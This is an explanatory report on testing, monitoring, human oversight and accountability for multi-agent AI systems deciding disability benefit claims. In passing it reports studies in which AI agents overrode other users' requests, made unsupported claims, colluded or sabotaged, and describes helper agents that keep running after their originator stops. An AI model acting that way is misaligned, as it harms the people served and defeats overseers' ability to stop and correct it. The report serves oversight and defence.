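Even a representative sample contains few unusual cases. If 1% of claimants had treatment in more than one region, the 3,000 would include about 30 of them. Even if the system made no errors on those 30, its error rate for the group could still be 9.5%, or about 380 wrong decisions a year among 4,000 people. The agency should test extra claims from groups at particular risk and report their results separately.

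Someone also has to work out the right decision in every trial. At an hour each, 30,000 trials would take one person about 18 years. A language model could mark them much faster, but Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge may share the errors of the agents it assesses. The agency would have to check a sample of the judge's marks, including cases where it found no fault, against those of qualified people.

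### Testing across organisations

No participant can test the whole system alone, because none can run the others' agents at will, and claimants can choose new assistants at any time. The organisations can either bring their agents into a shared test environment or build simulated stand-ins for one another's agents.

In a shared test environment, each organisation connects the agent version it intends to use, and the agents all work on the same invented claimants. This can reveal differences in how the agents interpret a message. But it is expensive, and the results are no longer valid once any participant changes its agent. The organisations also have to agree on who runs the environment and who sees the results. Invented records may be tidier than real ones, but using real records would require a legal basis and strict controls.

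Testing with simulated partners is cheaper. The agency could run thousands of claims overnight against simulated versions of the health service's agent, including some that respond slowly or make mistakes. However, the agency would build its own assumptions into the simulations. If it thinks "stable" means that a condition is under control, its simulated health service will probably use the word that way too, and the tests will pass even if the real health service means something different.

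It makes sense to run large numbers of tests in simulation and use joint trials to check that the simulations are realistic. The health service could also supply a few hundred difficult summaries and explain what each one means. The agency would run them through its drafting agent and return the results. For claimants' assistants, the agency could open a practice version of its service where providers submit invented claims. Careful providers would be more likely to use it, so the agency would still need to simulate bad ones.

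*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when several people each have their own agent and the agents share a resource. The study simulated the users in four environments, with tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four, the group did worse than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

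Different remedies worked for different tasks. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. For group orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failures than retrying did. A benefits agency therefore shouldn't assume that a fix from another setting will work in its own setting. Paliskara and colleagues have released three of the environments as a benchmark, MAMUBench, but these do not cover a claim that passes from one organisation to the next.

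### Safety tests on teams of agents

Testers should also look at how a team of agents reaches its results. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and software company. The teams were better at achieving business goals but behaved less ethically. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. According to Anthropic, agents work together well when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle to work as peers. This is a reason to keep the handoffs between agents in a benefit claim narrow and structured.

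*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team, in which 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access. An automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. These safety controls do not measure how often a team misbehaves. The setting was unusually favourable, because one organisation governed every agent and a computer could check each step of the proof.

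The project's technical difficulties are more relevant to a benefits agency. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The agency should test its chain at the full load of 1,600 claims a day, and at several times that, before relying on results from small trials.

### Benchmarks for the public sector

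An agency short of time might prefer to rely on published benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined whether existing ones are suitable. They drew their criteria from research on public administration and automation. A good benchmark should:

- test meaningful tasks joined into a process, in which some tasks depend on the results of others
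- use realistic tasks and data
- cover work that public bodies do, or work under similar requirements
- report the cost of running the agent
- report fairness, for example by comparing results between groups

The requirement to test a whole process has a practical basis. Rystrøm and colleagues note that studies of failures such as the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS system often criticise focusing too much on the decision itself and neglecting the steps before and after it. In the disability claim, a benchmark that supplied a perfect medical summary and tested only the draft would miss the lost pain clinic.

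The researchers found over 1,300 papers about benchmarks for language-model agents by searching a preprint archive and major AI conferences. They used a language model to label each paper against the criteria. To check and improve the labels, they also had two people assess each of 54 papers by hand, and refined their definitions over three rounds.

No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 20.7% of papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, and one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks tested a connected process relevant to the public sector, in areas such as court administration, logistics and security.

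The language model agreed poorly with people about which benchmarks tested a process. In the comparison, it labelled 27.3% of papers that way, while people labelled 8.8%. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this makes their negative result safer, since even lenient labelling turned up no complete benchmark. But the model labelled fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than people did (15.2% against 23.5%), so the true number of relevant benchmarks may be higher than eight. The main finding does not depend heavily on that number, because almost no paper on any subject reported both cost and fairness.

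Rystrøm and colleagues accept that general benchmarks can measure skills that public bodies need, such as using office software or producing text in a required format. An agent that fails such a test is a poor candidate for handling claims, but passing is weak evidence that it is ready. The criteria Rystrøm and colleagues set for benchmarks do not require agents from different organisations to work together, so a benchmark with a single agent could meet them all.

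The benefits agency would therefore have to build its own test set from closed claims whose decisions experienced caseworkers have rechecked. To measure fairness, it would need to know which claimants belong to groups at risk, and its files may not record this. It should also withhold some of the claims from suppliers. Otherwise a supplier could tune its agent to the test, and a good score would no longer show how the agent handles claims it has not seen.

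## Monitoring and human oversight in operation

Once the five agents are handling real claims, the benefits agency has to notice when they go wrong and respond. Monitoring covers the first task. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, describes monitoring as detecting worrying behaviour, which can then trigger automated safeguards or human review. Oversight also requires the people responsible to understand what they see and have the power to intervene.

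If refusals doubled overnight, an official could detect the change from a chart. For oversight, the official would also need to trace it to a new version of the health service's agent and hold back the letters until someone had rechecked the claims. Robodebt, which went ahead despite government lawyers' warnings, shows that a problem can be detected without being stopped.

### What an agency can watch

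| What to watch | Example of a warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | Blank fields rise from 5% to 20% after an update | A complete form can still contain the wrong date |
| Disagreement between agents | A second checker starts rejecting drafts about back injuries | Agents may agree because they make the same mistake |
| Overrides by officers | Officers reject most drafts about one condition | A low rate may mean good drafts or careless officers |
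| Error rates by group | Refusals of people with rare conditions are wrong more often | Someone must recheck decisions to know which are wrong |
| Reliance between agents | Most refusals depend on a single agent's statement | Heavy reliance does no harm if the statement is right |

Handoffs are easiest to monitor when agents exchange fixed fields instead of free text. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching a readable summary to each handoff that lists the sender, the receiver, the task and the relevant context. An official could then follow a claim through the chain without reading every message. The summaries would make it easy to count unanswered requests to the health service, but they would not reveal that two agents use "stable" to mean different things.

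A serious failure in a small group can go unnoticed in overall figures. Suppose the agency normally refuses 30% of claims, and a fault raises the rate to 60% among the 1% of claimants who have had treatment in more than one region. The overall rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, well within its normal daily variation, but the agency would refuse about 48 of the group's 80 claims that week instead of the usual 24. It would notice this quickly if it already counted the group separately. It would still have to recheck some of the refusals, because more refusals do not necessarily mean more errors.

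Reid and colleagues recommend using an interaction graph, which maps how information flows between agents, to see which agents rely on each other. If a draft refusal cited both the intake record and the fraud file for a false report of a return to work, the graph would trace both back to the same entry. It could also reveal gradual changes, such as a drafting agent increasingly citing the fraud score as a ground for refusal when the rules allow it only as a reason for further checks.

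Many models write out their reasoning before acting, but this text is becoming less dependable for monitoring, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute study (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

The five agents make at least four handoffs per claim, or 6,400 per working day, so software has to do most of the monitoring. That software may also use a language model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that when AI developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. The agency would have the same difficulty with an AI monitor, so it should test the monitor on known faults and not assume that a monitor built on the same model as the drafting agent will detect that agent's mistakes.

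### Automatic pauses

Some faults do too much damage before a person can react, as one in Knight Capital's trading software did. A circuit breaker automatically slows or stops a system when a measurement crosses a limit. Reid and colleagues describe tiered versions that first slow the agents and eventually stop the whole system, much as stock exchanges suspend trading during a crash. They also say the limits are hard to choose.

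Suppose again that the agency normally refuses 30% of its 1,600 daily claims. Chance alone would push the figure above 32.3% about six times a year and above 33.4% about once in three years. If a fault raised the underlying rate to 32%, it would cause 32 extra refusals a day. Pausing the system whenever refusals exceed 32.3% would catch the fault after two or three days on average. With a limit of 33.4%, this would take about nine days, and the fault would have caused nearly 300 extra refusals by then. Real claims vary by more than chance, so the agency would need to set its limits from its own records. It could also add up small deviations over several days, which would detect a persistent fault sooner for the same number of false alarms.

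The pause itself can harm people, because claimants get no income from an award while they wait for it. The agency could therefore hold refusals for checking while it continues to issue awards. This would be wrong if the fault made awards too low, so the agency should decide which decisions to pause based on the fault.

Reid and colleagues warn that agents can launch helper agents that keep running after the original has stopped. They recommend passing the stop signal down to the helpers and giving each agent a time limit. The benefits agency can do both with its own agents, but it cannot switch off the contractor's fraud-scoring agent. It can, however, stop using the scores.

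### Harmful patterns across organisations

Each organisation can monitor its own agents closely and still miss harm that is visible only in their combined data. Suppose the contractor also sells its fraud-scoring model to a housing agency and a tax office, and all three public bodies deal with the same 400,000 people. Each flags 2% of them for extra checks. If the flags were unrelated, all three bodies would flag the same person in only about three cases (0.02³ × 400,000). If the shared model picked out the same people each time, 8,000 people would face delays to their benefits, housing and tax refunds all at once, although each body's own flag rate would still be 2%.

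Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations in a federated system build shared monitoring for such patterns. They cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Public bodies could likewise pool counts of refusals, blank fields and late replies. If several agencies' requests to one clinic suddenly went unanswered, they could see from the pooled counts that the problem was probably in the clinic's system, instead of each investigating its own.

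However, counts could not reveal the 8,000 people flagged three times. Someone would have to match individuals across the three bodies, perhaps using coded identifiers, and report only how many people appeared on all three lists. The matching would need a legal basis and strict limits on access, because a combined list of suspected fraudsters could do a lot of damage if it leaked or another agency started using it.

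The banks in the Swift trial also had a common interest in catching fraudsters. Organisations that pooled their monitoring of public decisions would be disclosing signs of their own failures, and a contractor might fear losing its contract. Even with full cooperation, pooling would only detect worrying patterns. The organisations would still have to agree on who investigates them and who can order a pause. The *Singapore Consensus* lists the monitoring of groups of deployed agents among its research priorities and describes risk management for multi-agent systems as ongoing research, so a public body could not simply buy a mature product.

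Sharing incidents directly is simpler and can work faster than waiting for a statistical pattern. Suppose the health service discovers that its agent left out one clinic's records for nine working days. It fixes the fault, but the benefits agency received about 14,400 claims during those days and does not know that some of its decisions need reopening. A report giving the dates, the agent's version and the clinic's name would let the agency find the affected people in its records. Reid and colleagues recommend making such reports a condition of taking part in a shared system.

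Public incident databases are a poor substitute for a shared reporting system. According to Reid and colleagues, they mostly capture harms that are already public, while organisations often keep quiet about failures they discover internally to protect their reputation. A shared system would therefore need to make prompt reporting safer for a supplier than silence, for example by penalising concealment more heavily than an honest mistake.

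### A human in the loop

Agencies often reassure the public that a person makes the final decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for that person. Someone *in* the loop approves each decision, someone *on* the loop watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and someone *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. It also notes that these models assumed a human receiving the output of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. In the benefit claim, the officer is in the loop only at the last step, where she can reject the draft, but five agents have already influenced what she reads.

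Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. One of the two flaws Green found is that people appear unable to do the job the policies give them. They accept bad advice and override good advice, and training does not reliably solve the problem.

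The second flaw follows from the first. If human approval is supposed to make an algorithm safe, an agency can adopt a faulty one without fixing it, and the agency and its supplier can more easily avoid responsibility when the algorithm causes harm. Green therefore thinks that requiring human oversight can be worse than ineffective, because it makes people comfortable with systems they ought to reject.

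Avola, a benefits tool, is described in a public register of algorithms as only supporting caseworkers, who have the final say. This is the kind of reassurance Green criticises, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls it "comforting but shaky". Avola applies legal rules instead of learning from data, so caseworkers may assume that it simply implements the law and stop questioning it. But a fixed rule can itself be unlawful, as Robodebt's was. The study identified caseworkers' unquestioning trust as a way the system could wrongly deny benefits, but did not measure how often this happens.

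#### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the bias persists with new AI tools, though its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably.

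Correcting a benefit decision can take much more effort than correcting a label. An officer might need only one click to approve a draft, but have to contact a hospital and write out reasons to reject it. The agency could reduce this difference in effort by letting officers return a doubtful draft with one click for another team to investigate.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants made an identification, received AI advice and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the West Point sample. These rates may understate how often the officer handling the benefit claim would accept a wrong recommendation, because the officer starts with a finished draft, while participants had to form their own view first.

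The experiment also measured only errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice. Omissions are at least as serious for the benefits agency. When the medical summary leaves out the pain clinic, the officer has no wrong statement to reject and nothing to prompt her to search for more records.

There is also evidence that experienced staff are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the result, or gave experts tasks unlike their normal work. When experts did realistic tasks, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is a good reason not to apply the worst laboratory results directly to trained benefits officers. However, these officers may lack the time and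 the incentive to be careful that a study can give its participants.

An AI system can influence more than whether someone accepts its answer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can change what people pay attention to, how confident they feel and how responsible they consider themselves, even if they keep full formal authority. For example, an officer who reads a high fraud score before the medical summary may treat ordinary gaps in the evidence as suspicious. She might then write her own reasons for refusing the claim and believe she decided independently.

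Better explanations might help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions in a parole experiment, which suggests that changes to the interface can sometimes improve oversight. The study measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is an imperfect measure because people should agree with correct advice. In the benefit claim, an explanation could expose misuse of the evidence in the file, but it could not tell the officer about a clinic that no agent had found.

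Human review therefore probably catches some errors, particularly when trained staff have time to look for them. But the agency's assurance case depends on officers catching at least 80% of wrongful draft refusals, and none of these studies can establish that the agency's own officers would reach that rate with its agents and claims.

### How many officers review takes

The time officers have for each review may matter more than their psychology. If officers spend 20 minutes on each of 400,000 claims a year, the agency needs about 133,000 hours of review, or about 89 officers working 1,500 hours each. At three minutes per claim, it needs only about 13 officers.

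| | 20-minute reviews | 3-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per year | 133,333 | 20,000 |
| Officers needed | About 89 | About 13 |
| Claims per officer per day | 18 | 120 |

In both cases the agency can truthfully say that a person reviews every claim. In three minutes, though, an officer can do little more than read the draft and check that it matches the summary. She has no time to check the summary against the hospital records.

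If 1% of claims lead to a wrongful draft refusal, each of the 13 officers would see roughly one per day among 120 drafts. Suppose they catch 40% of these instead of the required 80%. They would miss 2,400 a year, and if the agency corrected half of those within 30 days, 1,200 would remain, three times the limit in the assurance case. More accurate agents would make fewer errors but could also make officers less attentive. If the agents' error rate fell to 0.1%, an officer would see one wrongful refusal in about eight working days, after approving nearly a thousand other drafts.

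Human reviews may well be short. *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a University of Michigan news item, quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that the government no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

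Rojas said agents would have minimal privileges, and the department would need a strong risk framework, well-protected networks and continuous monitoring before letting them run without a person. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop because of the security threat from AI.

Rojas's remarks show that staff cuts can push an agency towards less review while it relies more on AI. The remarks concerned AI work in general and are not evidence that the department has removed human review from benefit decisions. The safeguards Rojas described are sensible for security, since network monitoring can detect an agent that tries to open a forbidden database. But such monitoring may miss a wrongful refusal that involves only permitted actions, as when an agent misreads "stable" but opens the right file, uses the right template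 and sends the draft to the right officer.

### Making human review effective

Reid and colleagues recommend reviewing actions according to risk. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people examine those that are serious, unusual or hard to undo. Suppose the benefits agency gives a full 20-minute review to every draft refusal (120,000 claims a year) and to a random 2% of the remaining 280,000 claims. It would need about 28 officers, instead of the 89 needed to review every claim in full.

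The main weakness is that someone has to decide in advance which claims are risky. If 0.5% of the awards were too low, 1,400 people would receive too little money each year. The random sample would include about 28 of them, which would be enough to alert the agency to the problem but not to find everyone affected. The agency also should not let the drafting agent choose which of its drafts to check, because its confidence may be highest on claims it has misinterpreted.

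Limiting each officer's workload protects the time needed for review. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum for each level of risk and tracking approvals per hour, time spent on each case, the age of the queue and the rate of overrides. If the work exceeds the limit, the agency must slow the agents down, pause less important work or add reviewers. Managers could then no longer clear a backlog by quietly cutting reviews from 20 minutes to three.

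Even with limits, however, the agency may have too few staff to review every request promptly. If assistants acting for 20,000 claimants request reassessments on one morning, full reviews would take about 6,700 hours. Ten extra officers working six hours a day would need over five months to finish them. The agency would have to decide who waits, and it might need to make provisional payments to people who have no other income.

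Planted errors test whether officers are still paying attention. The agency adds drafts with known mistakes to the normal workload, records how many the officers catch, and makes sure none of these drafts leads to a real letter. If officers catch 150 out of 200, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 81%, so the agency could not tell whether they were meeting the 80% target. With 800 planted drafts and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to 72–78%, which would show that officers were missing the target.

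The test covers only mistakes that someone thought to plant. If the agency has never realised that doctors use "stable" differently, it won't plant a draft with that error. Reid and colleagues also suggest having people re-examine real past cases with plenty of time, then comparing their findings with what reviewers caught under normal pressure. This can reveal unexpected errors if the second reviewers can see the original records and not only the agents' summaries. The agency should use the results from planted drafts mainly to judge the system rather than individual officers, because each of the 13 officers would see only about 60 of the 800 planted drafts a year, too few to distinguish a slightly careless officer from an unlucky one.

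Tests of this kind would supply some of the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The agency could not assume that officers will catch 80% of bad drafts just because a policy tells them to. It would also have to repeat the tests after launch, because officers may be less vigilant after two years and a later manager may change staffing levels.

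Finally, reviewers need real power to stop the agents or reverse what they have done. Reid and colleagues list pausing a workflow, withdrawing an agent's access to tools, undoing actions that have not yet taken effect, and switching to manual work. The benefits agency could hold refusal letters for a day, so that an officer who finds a fault in the afternoon can stop the morning's letters too. Officers also need to know that managers will not punish them if their interventions lower the office's output. But more power to intervene won't improve their judgement, and Green's evidence on harmful overrides suggests that the agency should check a sample of rejected drafts as well as approved ones.

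An agency can switch to manual work only if enough people still know how to do it. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for humans so that they keep their skills. Deciding 5% of the agency's 400,000 claims from scratch, at an hour each, would take about 13 officers, as many as it would need to review every claim for three minutes. Deciding all of them from scratch would take about 267. An agency that kept only a small review team could pause its agents for a few days, but after a week 8,000 people would be waiting for a decision.

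The benefits agency cannot reverse some effects itself. It can withdraw a refusal and pay the money it owes, but if the contractor has already passed a false fraud flag to the housing agency, the benefits agency cannot delete the flag from that agency's files or undo a decision made there. It can only report the error and ask the housing agency to act.

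## Accountability when no one controls the whole system

If a false fraud flag causes someone to lose her benefit and then delays her housing application, the contractor, the benefits agency and the housing agency have all contributed to the harm, and each can blame the other two. She needs someone who must explain what happened and who will face consequences if the explanation is poor.

### What accountability requires

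In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist.

| Element | In the benefit claim | How it can fail |
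|---|---|---|
| Actor | The benefits agency, which signed the refusal | Each organisation says another one was in charge |
| Forum | An appeal tribunal or a parliamentary committee | The tribunal can examine the agency but not the contractor |
| Account | The agency explains how the agents and the officer reached the refusal | The agency does not know |
| Judgement | The tribunal finds that the agency should have asked about other clinics | The tribunal cannot tell whether anyone was careless |
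| Consequences | The agency pays what it owes and has to change the system | The agency apologises and carries on |

Publishing information is not enough for accountability, because an agency could publish its error rates every month without anyone having the right to question it about them. Accountability also requires consequences, but these need not be formal penalties. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, and notes that ombudsmen in many countries are effective even though they cannot punish anyone, partly because parliaments act on their reports.

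Causation, blame, legal liability and the duty to explain may each fall on a different party. If the medical-evidence agent leaves the pain clinic out of its summary, it has helped to cause the refusal. An engineer who ignored three warnings about missing regions deserves blame. The benefits agency may be liable for the unpaid money even if its own staff did nothing wrong. Its chief executive may have to explain what happened to parliament, even if she was not yet in the job at the time.

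An AI agent can cause an outcome, but it is not an actor in Bovens's sense because it has no job or licence to lose. The people and organisations behind it have to account for what it does.

### Many hands

Many officials contribute to a government decision in many different ways, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

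*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains why it is a mistake to hold only individuals or only the organisation responsible. A forum that looks only for guilty individuals may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or let a leader "take responsibility" without facing personal consequences. If it holds only the organisation responsible, it treats the official who ignored a warning the same as the one who raised it.

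Bovens lists four strategies that forums use: holding to account the organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all the others, or each person for their own contribution. In the disability case, a court would probably choose the organisation, because it would not then have to work out which official did what. Letting the tribunal choose any member would be just as quick, but it might blame the officer who signed the letter and had only three minutes to read the file.

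All four strategies assume that everyone involved in a decision belongs to a single organisation, but the five agents belong to four organisations, and no one has authority over all four. The forums that hold these organisations to account are also separate. The health service may answer to a health regulator, the contractor to the agency under its contract, and the agency to a tribunal. Each forum could examine its own part and find nothing wrong, even if the refusal resulted from two organisations using "stable" differently.

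### The responsibility gap

A second difficulty comes from the technology. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine's operating manual specifies what the machine will do, so the operator has control and is therefore responsible. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

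Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that keep learning after they are sold upset this division. In one of his examples, a lift adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society faces what he calls a responsibility gap.

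The language models handling the benefit claim may not learn in this way, since most models keep the same parameters while in use. But the argument still applies, because the agency cannot predict what five of them will produce together from an unfamiliar file.

### The nearest human

Even when no one controls the whole system, someone usually gets blamed when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the blame often falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

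Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission largely did too. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room, in a plant whose managers had tolerated clogged filters for weeks.

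The officer who signs the refusal is in a similar position. Her name is on the letter, so the decision looks like hers to anyone who doesn't know how many drafts she has to approve in a day. She may still be at fault if she ignored an obvious contradiction in the file. A fair forum would also ask who gave her only three minutes to review the draft, what the draft left out, and whether she could have found it.

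### Does anyone have to answer?

The case for a gap in accountability can be put as a short argument:

1. People answer only for outcomes that they can control and foresee.
2. Nobody controls or foresees what the five agents produce together.
3. So nobody answers for it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but neither premise is convincing as it stands.

The first is plausible for blame but false for accountability. In parliamentary systems such as the UK's, a minister answers to parliament for mistakes by officials she has never met. She has to explain them and may lose her job, even if nobody believes she made them herself. She took on this duty by accepting the office.

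Strict liability, another exception, makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault, and many countries apply a version of it to makers of defective products. A legislature could likewise make the benefits agency compensate every claimant it wrongly refuses. A good argument for this is that the agency saves money by automating and can spread the cost of errors over all taxpayers, whereas the claimant may have no other income. However, strict liability does not by itself produce an explanation, and an agency with a large enough budget could treat the compensation as a running cost and leave the defect in its system uncorrected.

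Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together and says he will separate them only where necessary. Public decisions require separating them almost from the start, because ministers and agencies have duties that do not depend on personal fault.

The second premise rests on a confusion between a particular outcome and a kind of outcome. According to Thompson, an executive who should have known that a kind of mistake was likely cannot plead ignorance just because she did not foresee a specific error by a specific subordinate. The benefits agency's assurance case allows for up to 400 lasting wrongful refusals a year. The agency could not have known that this woman would be wrongly refused, but it had predicted this kind of harm.

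Harm from interactions between agents is also foreseeable in general terms. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that problems between agents in government services could accidentally disclose citizens' private data. It adds that no framework requires or enables AI laboratories to test how their agents interact with those of other laboratories. A public agency that connects agents after such warnings can hardly claim that every harmful interaction was unforeseeable.

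Nobody controls every step of the claim, but the agency chose to connect the five agents, owns the service that sends the letters, and decides how many officers to employ. Sill (2026) argues in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* that agencies should have enforceable accountability for their vendors' AI as well as their own. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. That excuse is weaker for an agency that already had caseworkers as an alternative.

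The contractor might say that a competitor would have supplied a similar fraud model if it had declined the work. Thompson replies that if this excused one supplier, it would excuse them all, and no one would be responsible for supplying the model even though one of them did.

Part of the gap argument survives these objections. Thompson accepts that even after a forum has blamed every individual as far as is fair, the harm may still be far larger than anything they did wrong. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider it "too quick" to conclude from such cases that individual responsibility is insufficient in principle, and attribute that conclusion to the method used to reach it. The dispute matters less for a public agency than it might seem, because the duties to explain, compensate and repair remain even if no individual can fairly be blamed for the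 rest of the harm.

Thompson proposes making specific people responsible for the design of the organisation. Their job is to watch for structural faults and correct them, or recommend corrections, before the next disaster. They need to be independent and to know the organisation well, which are hard to combine because the best information usually comes from colleagues and friends inside it.

In the benefit claim, one person at the agency could be responsible for monitoring the whole chain, with a contractual right to see the other organisations' records and the power to stop using the fraud scores. If this person received three reports about patients treated in two regions and did nothing, and a fourth patient then lost her benefit, the tribunal would know whom to question, even if nobody could tell which agent had made the error.

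### Why answerability needs facts

Naming someone in advance guarantees that a person will appear before the forum, but not that the person can explain what went wrong. The chief executive may tell a parliamentary committee that she takes full responsibility. But if she does not know why the summary left out the clinic, the committee cannot judge whether the agency was careless, unlucky or badly served by its contractor, and the agency cannot prevent the same error from happening again. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's view that accountability "involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", as well as applying standards and sanctions.

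This is a strong objection to relying on job titles alone, but it doesn't justify making the claimant wait. Once the agency knows she was entitled to the benefit, it can pay her the same day. It needs to know the causes to fix the fault, find others affected, and share the cost fairly with its partners.

Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents that caused it and to their principals. Linking an agent to its principal depends mainly on identity records. Even when every agent's principal is known, an investigation can still fail to identify which agents caused the outcome.

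### Three ways to lose the cause

Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why investigators may be unable to name the agent at fault. All three could arise from the same wrongful refusal, a letter saying that the claimant's spinal injury doesn't qualify her for the benefit when it does.

The records may be missing. Suppose the appeal takes six months and the health service deletes its agent's search history after 90 days. The agency can prove that it asked for records from "all places of treatment", but nobody can establish whether the medical-evidence agent searched the pain clinic and found nothing, or never searched it. The records may also exist but be difficult to match, for example if the health service files them by patient number, the contractor files them by its own case code, and neither keeps the agency's claim number.

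Complete records may not reveal which step was decisive. Suppose investigators have all 240 entries for the claim. The intake agent put the clinic's name in a notes field instead of the list of places to search. The medical-evidence agent did not read the notes, and its summary described the injury as "stable". The drafting agent took this to mean "under control", and the officer approved the refusal. The claim might have succeeded if any one of the agents' four steps had been corrected, or if the officer had been more careful.

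The agency can investigate by rerunning the claim with a single step corrected, repeating each run because results vary. If restoring the clinic's name led to an award in 18 of 20 runs, and replacing "stable" with a plain description did so in only 5, the loss of the clinic's name would look like the more important fault. This works only if every organisation has kept the version of its agent that handled the claim. It is also a poor guide to blame, because a checker that should have caught the mistake may be as much at fault as the agent that made it.

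Finally, there may be no decisive step. Suppose the drafting agent adds up points for doubts about the evidence and recommends refusal at 10 points or more. Five different agents each record one small doubt worth 3 points, such as a late letter, a gap in treatment or an unanswered question. Each doubt is reasonable to record. Together they total 15 points, and removing any one would leave 12, so the claimant would still have lost if any one agent had not recorded its doubt.

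Four doubts are enough to reach the 10 points needed for a refusal, and here there were five. Under the usual test of causation, an action is a cause only if the refusal would not have happened without it, so none of the five qualifies. Thompson uses a broader test for such cases, which counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of the surplus ones. All five then qualify, which is more sensible but leaves the tribunal with five minor causes and no culprit. Reid and colleagues likewise conclude that such harm can be attributed only to the whole set of agents. Accountability is better directed at the rule itself, since somebody at the agency decided that small doubts should add up to a refusal.

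### Finding the faulty step automatically

An agency with hundreds of wrongful refusals a year would want software to do at least the first part of this search. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it. They collected records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the agent and step responsible for the decisive error, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed.

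The researchers gave models the whole record at once, gave it to them one step at a time, or had them repeatedly choose which half of the remaining record to search. The best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the faulty step 14.2%. Some methods did worse than chance. A benefits agency using tools with this accuracy on 400 wrongful refusals would identify the wrong agent in about 186 cases and the wrong step in about 343.

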